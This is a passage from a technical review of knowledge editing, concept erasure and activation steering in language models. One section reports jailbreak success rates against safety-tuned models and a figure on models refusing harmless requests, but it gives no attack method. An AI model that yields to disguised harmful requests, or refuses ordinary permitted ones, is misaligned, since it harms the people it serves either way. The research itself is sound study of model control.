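All 12 correlations are positive and statistically significant, so new answers to which a model assigns low probability tend to be harder to edit into it. But for ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J, the largest of the three models, the relationship explains less than 1% of the variation.

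We should expect some correlation, because both measures involve the same word's probability and an unlikely word needs a larger push, as it does in steering. ROME can partly compensate, since it searches for a stronger push when an answer is unlikely.

Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation with the probability of the original answer. The old answer can be weak without the new one being likely, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the results on strong facts. The last column of this invented example shows how far the new answer's logit has to rise to overtake the old answer's.

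| Fact | Old answer | New answer | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.001 | 5.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A and B have the same perplexity, although the model gives the old answer a much higher probability in A. The old answers in B and C are equally improbable, but C is far easier to edit. Making the old answer three times as likely adds 1.1 to the rise needed, while making the new answer a hundred times less likely adds 4.6. Among facts that a model already answers correctly, the old answer's probability can vary only by a factor of a few, whereas the new answer's can vary by many powers of ten, so the new answer's probability should mostly determine the rise needed.

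The lack of correlation is also only weak evidence that strong old facts are easy to replace. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the original answer to only 18% of CounterFact prompts and GPT-J to 30%, so most of the old facts in the test were not strong. Ge and colleagues also scored only the original prompts, and Ma and colleagues found little effect of popularity on those prompts either.

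LMEnt found that false answers were easier to insert when they rarely appeared with the subject. This is consistent with the result on perplexingness, because two names can often appear together without one being a likely answer to a question about the other. For example, France and Rome often appear together in Wikipedia, but "Rome" is a very unlikely answer to a question about France's capital. What the model has learned about the pair may even compete with the edit.

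The new answer's familiarity may also affect how long an edit lasts. In the examples that *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined by hand, edits that disappeared after further training tended to have rare new answers, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Models that lost an edit didn't always return to the original answer. One model that had been edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" answered "London" after losing the edit.

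Ge and colleagues also compared specific facts with abstract ones, using 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. All three models assigned higher perplexity to the statement that a cat is a kind of plant than to the statement that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog. Edits to abstract facts were significantly less effective than edits to specific ones in only three of the 12 combinations of model and method, all with ROME or MEMIT on GPT-2 models. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) likewise found the most specific facts easiest to edit with another method, MEND, but facts at the middle level of abstraction were usually harder to edit than the most general ones.

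### Two edits with nearly the same key

An edit can also fail because of another edit. ROME and MEMIT find a fact by its key, the neuron activations at the last token of the subject. "LeBron James plays for" and "LeBron James is a citizen of" therefore have almost the same key, although they concern different facts.

Suppose a researcher first changes James's team and then his citizenship. If the citizenship edit adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the layer's output for the citizenship key, it also adds $c\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the output for the team key, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two keys. This assumes keys of length 1 and leaves out ROME's correction for how keys usually vary. With a team key of (1, 0) and a citizenship key of (0.95, 0.31), $c$ is 0.95.

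Suppose also that the team edit put the new team 4 logits ahead of the old one, and that the whole of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ would cut this lead by 5.

| Similarity of keys | Share of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that reaches the team key | New team's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 95% | −0.75 |

In the last row, the model outputs the old team again. Similar keys do harm only if the second edit also happens to work against the first answer. When MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, it needs a single matrix that returns two different outputs for nearly the same key, so the result is a compromise between them.

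Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested whether edits to the same subject interfere with each other, using a benchmark with an average of 4.9 facts per subject. CounterFact averages 1.1, so the problem mostly doesn't show up there. When the first and last edits in a series were about the same subject, the first edit scored much lower than when they were about different subjects. The keys of two edits to one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. ROME, MEMIT and a related method all had this problem, while three methods that don't use such keys did not, though they were less effective overall. In a test of MEMIT on GPT-J, success on both original and reworded prompts fell as the number of edits per subject rose, but answers about other subjects stayed about as accurate.

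*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a more general version of this result. In a long series of edits, each edit can disturb original facts and earlier edits by an amount that depends on how much their representations overlap. In real models, these overlaps average about zero but have heavy tails, so most pairs of facts should barely affect each other and a few should interfere strongly.

### A hundred capitals

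Facts about different subjects can overlap too. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B with batches of 100 facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]". MEMIT succeeded on 71% of them in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in a batch that was half French and half Chinese. It succeeded on 86% of 100 zsRE facts with varied relations, translated into the same two languages. AlphaEdit showed a similar drop.

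Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the shared concept and sentence pattern, but the groups also differ in strength. Capitals are likely among the facts a model represents most strongly, whereas many of the original answers in zsRE are weak. The lower success on capitals could therefore be another case of strong facts being harder to replace. This objection applies less to the differences between the three groups of capitals, but with 100 edits per group, only the difference between 71% and 56% is clearly larger than chance. A better control would use equally well-known facts with different relations.

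Their own method tries to remove the overlap. It takes unrelated facts with the same sentence pattern, finds the main directions in which their hidden states vary, and removes those directions from each edit vector. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, then

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_{\text{orth}}=\boldsymbol{\Delta}-UU^\top\boldsymbol{\Delta}$$

A small network then learns to apply the edit at the subject's tokens, while the model's weights stay fixed. After 2,000 edits from zsRE, this method succeeded on 94.2% of the original prompts in Llama-3-8B, compared with 87.1% for MEMIT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the shared directions, because the method also differs from MEMIT in using the small network.

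### Counting shared entries

In most models, overlap between facts is a matter of degree. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) could count it exactly in *EngramEdit* because they edited a model with conditional memory. Such a model has a large table with one vector for each short sequence of tokens, and it looks up the vectors for the sequences that appear in the text. For a question about "the employer of Alex", it might look up the entries for "of Alex" and "employer of Alex". EngramEdit changes only these entries.

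After 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 facts (8.7%) shared at least one updated entry with another edited fact. These facts accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on the original prompt, a failure rate of about 11%, compared with 0.02% for the rest. They might also differ in other ways, such as having shorter or more common names, but a second experiment suggests that the shared entries themselves are responsible. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes separately for each wording of each fact, instead of finding one change that suited all the wordings that used an entry, success on zsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4%.

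However, overlap between different wordings of the same fact is useful. In a run with 2,000 edits, only about 2% of reworded prompts used none of the entries updated for their fact, but these prompts accounted for half of all failures on rewordings. The table shows the trade-off by giving success rates, in per cent, when the researchers edited only entries for token sequences of certain lengths.

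| Length in tokens | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 2 to 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 1 to 4 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Short sequences occur in more wordings of a fact, but also in more unrelated questions. Extending the edits to single tokens lowered performance on unrelated facts by about 11 points and brought no benefit.

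### Effects on other facts

In EngramEdit, the damage to unrelated facts was also concentrated among those that shared entries with the edited facts. Of the questions that the model had answered correctly before the 2,000 edits, it got 3.2% wrong afterwards. The figure was 0.3% for questions that used no updated entry, and 80% of the new errors were on questions that used only entries updated for other facts.

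Whether an edit's side effects on other facts depend on the strength of the edited fact remains unknown. Gottesman, Ma, Ge and their colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared, but did not compare side effects between strong and weak facts.

AlphaEdit tries to prevent side effects directly. Before applying a weight change $\Delta$, it multiplies the change by a matrix $P$ that removes the directions used by a sample of existing keys. For each protected key $\mathbf{k}$, $P\mathbf{k}$ is zero, so the output stays the same:

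$$(W+\Delta P)\,\mathbf{k}=W\mathbf{k}$$

This protects existing facts in the sample, but it can't separate two edits with the same key. It also doesn't always protect unrelated facts better than MEMIT does. Yu and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 67% on unrelated facts, compared with 88% for MEMIT, although it did better on reworded prompts (93% against 70%). In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods were nearly equal on unrelated facts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed the method's main results on the original models, but in Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, AlphaEdit's scores on reworded prompts and unrelated facts fell to nearly zero.

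Scores on unrelated facts can also miss broader damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applied 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B in sequence, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to chance. The paper also found that an edited model could score well on unrelated facts and still weigh its own memory against a document differently than before, even for unedited facts.

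## Training models to hold concepts more cleanly

Correlations across concepts don't establish whether a clean representation causes good control. A stronger test is to change how cleanly a model represents a concept and see whether control improves. Braun's prompt types changed only the steering vector, and Shafran and Geva's causal probes changed only the probe, but two other groups changed the model itself. One fine-tuned models to name the harmful concepts in a request before answering it. For that study, strength here means how separable harmful and harmless requests are. The other group built thousands of named concepts into a model from the start of its training. For that model, strength means how accurately it detects those concepts and how well their directions match the words that express them.

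### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes hidden states so that a classifier can no longer tell whether a concept is present. Suppose a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and $\mathbf{s}$ is the mean difference between harmful and harmless ones. The covariance between the hidden state and the harmful label is $p(1-p)\,\mathbf{s}$. If it is zero, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A linear eraser that multiplies hidden states by a matrix $P$ therefore only needs

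$$P\,\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{0}$$

Erasing the concept removes one dimension out of thousands, and *LEACE* (2023) does it with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. If the two groups differ only by a shift along $\mathbf{s}$, none of the concept remains, and the model keeps any information that doesn't lie along $\mathbf{s}$.

Other arrangements are harder to erase. Suppose harmless requests lie on a circle of radius 1 and harmful ones on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, and the angle encodes the topic. The two groups have the same average, so linear erasure changes nothing, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre still tells them apart every time. Deleting both dimensions would remove the harm signal, but also the topic.

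*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that perfect erasure is infeasible in the general nonlinear case. According to its theorem, any edit that makes hidden states independent of the concept, without making them all identical, distorts them more than replacing them all with their overall average would. The circles are a counterexample. Moving every request to radius 1.5 erases harmfulness completely and keeps the topic, with an average squared distortion of 0.25. Replacing every request with the average gives a distortion of 2.5 if the groups are equally large. The proof wrongly assumes that an edited hidden state independent of the concept must be constant for each value of the concept.

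The edit to the circles required knowing their exact shape, so a weaker claim is more plausible. *LEACE* conjectures that, without such knowledge, it is intractable to block every nonlinear classifier and leave the rest of the hidden state undamaged. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier, but the protection didn't transfer to other kinds. Newer methods do better. Avitan's *MANCE* (2026) keeps edits within the region where natural hidden states lie and reports state-of-the-art nonlinear erasure, based on tests in 119 settings. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees for a method that learns a version of the hidden state independent of the concept. Nonlinear erasure is therefore difficult, but calling it infeasible is too strong.

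### Naming the harm before answering

Yang and colleagues' method, Concept Concentration, changes the model's training data to make linear edits easier. They used 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o rewrote the answers to reason about the request, list its concepts, check whether any are unsafe, and only then refuse or help. The later version of the paper, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, describes the aim as separating harmful concepts from benign ones. If the model has to name the harm, it should represent plain and disguised harmful requests similarly, with a simple boundary between them and harmless requests.

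They trained models with two methods that leave the original weights unchanged. ReFT learns a linear edit to the hidden state, and LoFiT learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get around safety training) that produced an unsafe answer, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model and method | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
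|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoFiT | 38.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B, LoFiT | 32.5 | 11.7 |

Ordinary ability didn't decline. With LoFiT, Llama averaged 43.6% on five mathematics and coding benchmarks with the original answers and 44.3% with the rewritten ones. Qwen also refused 21.2% of harmless requests instead of 32.8%.

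The safety gain is large, but the evidence that it comes from a cleaner representation is weak. Yang and colleagues show the change in separation with two-dimensional plots of hidden states and report no $d'$ or AUROC. A boundary that looks curved in such a plot can be flat in all 4,096 dimensions. Their theoretical argument also assumes that hidden states vary about equally in every direction, which is not true of real hidden states.

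Training on the rewritten answers also taught the model to write out an analysis before answering, which could help it recognise a disguised request even if its hidden states for the request were no cleaner. A comparison with other reasoning data suggests that this written analysis matters a lot. When LoFiT was trained on an earlier set of safety reasoning, without the concept format, jailbreaks succeeded 17.1% of the time in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen, which is about 80% of the improvement in Llama and over 90% in Qwen. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines", every kind of jailbreak succeeded more often. Naming the particular harm therefore helps, but it could do so through the text the model writes as well as through its hidden states.

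ReFT and LoFiT also learned their edits from the rewritten answers, so the step that was supposed to clean up the representation also controlled the model. A better test would retrain the model, freeze it, and apply the same existing linear edit to the old and new versions. Yang and colleagues tested a suitable edit, Affine Concept Editing, but only without the new data. In Llama it cut jailbreak success to 9.3%, but the average score on mathematics and coding was only 7.3%. If the new training did concentrate the harmful concepts along a line, the same edit should do much less damage afterward.

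### A model with named concepts built in

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Between its last layer and its output layer sits a concept module, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

$$\mathbf{h}=\sum_i k_i\mathbf{K}_i+\sum_j u_j\mathbf{U}_j+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

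The first sum covers about 33,000 known concepts. For each one, the module estimates how present the concept is ($k_i$, from 0 to 1) and multiplies the estimate by a learned vector, $\mathbf{K}_i$. An automatic annotator labelled each passage of the training text with these concepts, and the module was trained to detect them. The second sum covers about three times as many discovered concepts, which have no labels, so their meanings aren't known in advance. The module learns them by reconstructing what the known concepts leave out, with a penalty for overlapping them. The residual $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is whatever remains.

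Because the output layer is linear, a known concept adds exactly $k_i\mathbf{K}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_w$ to the logit of word $w$, where $\mathbf{u}_w$ is the word's output weight vector. But the known concepts, discovered concepts and residual always add up to the original hidden state, so splitting it this way doesn't by itself make the model rely on concepts. Training encourages that reliance by randomly dropping out the residual. In the finished base model, known and discovered concepts together accounted for 88% of the size of the logit contributions.

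To steer, Madsen and colleagues rescale the concept's vector to length 1, call it $\mathbf{e}_c$, and add it at every layer from a chosen depth onwards. They set its strength separately for each concept:

$$\gamma_c=\frac{\tau}{\max_w \mathbf{e}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}_w}$$

The target $\tau$ is the same for all concepts. With $\tau=6$, a concept whose unit vector raises its best word by 2 logits gets a strength of 3, and one that raises it by 0.5 gets a strength of 12. This removes the advantage of longer vectors. It also pushes harder on concepts with poor output alignment, so they may produce damaged text instead of a weak effect.

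To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues push in the opposite direction and also change the logits. Subtracting the concept's contribution from the logits would raise the logit of every word that points away from the concept. For academic publishing, this promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore lower the logits of only the words that the concept would have promoted.

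### Better steering from practice

A judge model gave texts for 72 random concepts two scores from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores. "Further training" means training on 10 billion more tokens, mostly ordinary text and mathematics.

| Version of Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not steered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
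| Pretrained, prompted | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Further training, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Further training with steering practice, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Final base model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The main results include no separate scores for discovered concepts and no scores for suppression. The claim that the model can be steered in both directions with both kinds of concept is therefore supported only by the design and by examples.

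The pretrained model had a dedicated vector for every known concept, yet steering reduced quality so much that prompting did better overall. About a third of concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active in the module at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the absence of added concept vectors during pretraining. That can't fully explain why a third of the concepts didn't respond, because pretraining didn't include added vectors for the other two thirds either. Rare concepts may have had too few examples for the model to learn good vectors. This would fit the prediction that weakly represented concepts are harder to steer, though rare concepts also differ in other ways.

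The researchers gave the model steering practice in four short phases, adding concept vectors while it was learning. One objective rewarded the module for registering the added concept, and another rewarded the model for producing words typical of it. The combined score rose from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly because quality improved, while scores on five ability benchmarks barely changed. This is close to a controlled comparison, but it mainly varied the path from concept to output.

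The measures of representation changed much less between the pretrained and final models. Concept-detection loss stayed at 0.002, and a judge's rating of how well each vector's top words matched its label went from 3.73 to 3.77 out of 5. However, overlap between known and discovered concepts fell by 19%, which could have contributed to the better steering. A low detection loss is also easy to reach, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. If a passage contains ten of 33,000 concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability would have a loss of about 0.003.

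None of these scores compares Steerling with an ordinary model steered in the usual way. AxBench's scores can't be used for that comparison because they also measure whether the answer follows an instruction.

### The cost in ability

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The instruction-tuned version did relatively worse, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 12 points below the mean of five similar models. These models also differ in their training data, so the gaps don't measure how much the concept module lowers scores.

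Madsen and colleagues estimated that penalty more directly by training smaller models with and without the module on the same data. They conclude that the module shifts the relationship between compute and prediction error by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. As compute increased over three orders of magnitude, the models with the module also got better at detecting concepts and at separating known concepts from discovered ones. The experiments didn't measure steering, so they can't show whether it improved too.

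### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

The pairs of small models would be a good starting point because the two models in each pair share their data and basic architecture. Researchers could steer both with ordinary mean-difference vectors. But the module would have changed how the concept affects the output as well as how it is represented, so either change could explain a difference in steering.

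One small-scale study suggests that fixing where a model represents a concept during training could make interventions on it more precise. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2026) used labels for less than 0.1% of the data to fix where a network represents a few chosen concepts, and let training arrange the rest. When they intervened on red, the damage to other inputs depended on how similar those inputs were to red, almost exactly in one test ($R^2=0.99$) but only loosely in another ($R^2=0.37$).

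Researchers could train a language model with labels for only a random half of the concepts. Both halves would share the same text, amount of training, architecture and output layer, and the model would not practise being steered on either. For each concept, the researchers would compute a mean difference from the same number of examples and measure $d'$ and output alignment on held-out text before steering, with the same limit on side effects. If the labelled concepts had a higher $d'$ and steered better than unlabelled concepts with the same output alignment, that would be good evidence that cleaner representation improves control. If the advantage disappeared at equal output alignment, the labels would have helped by connecting the concepts to their words.
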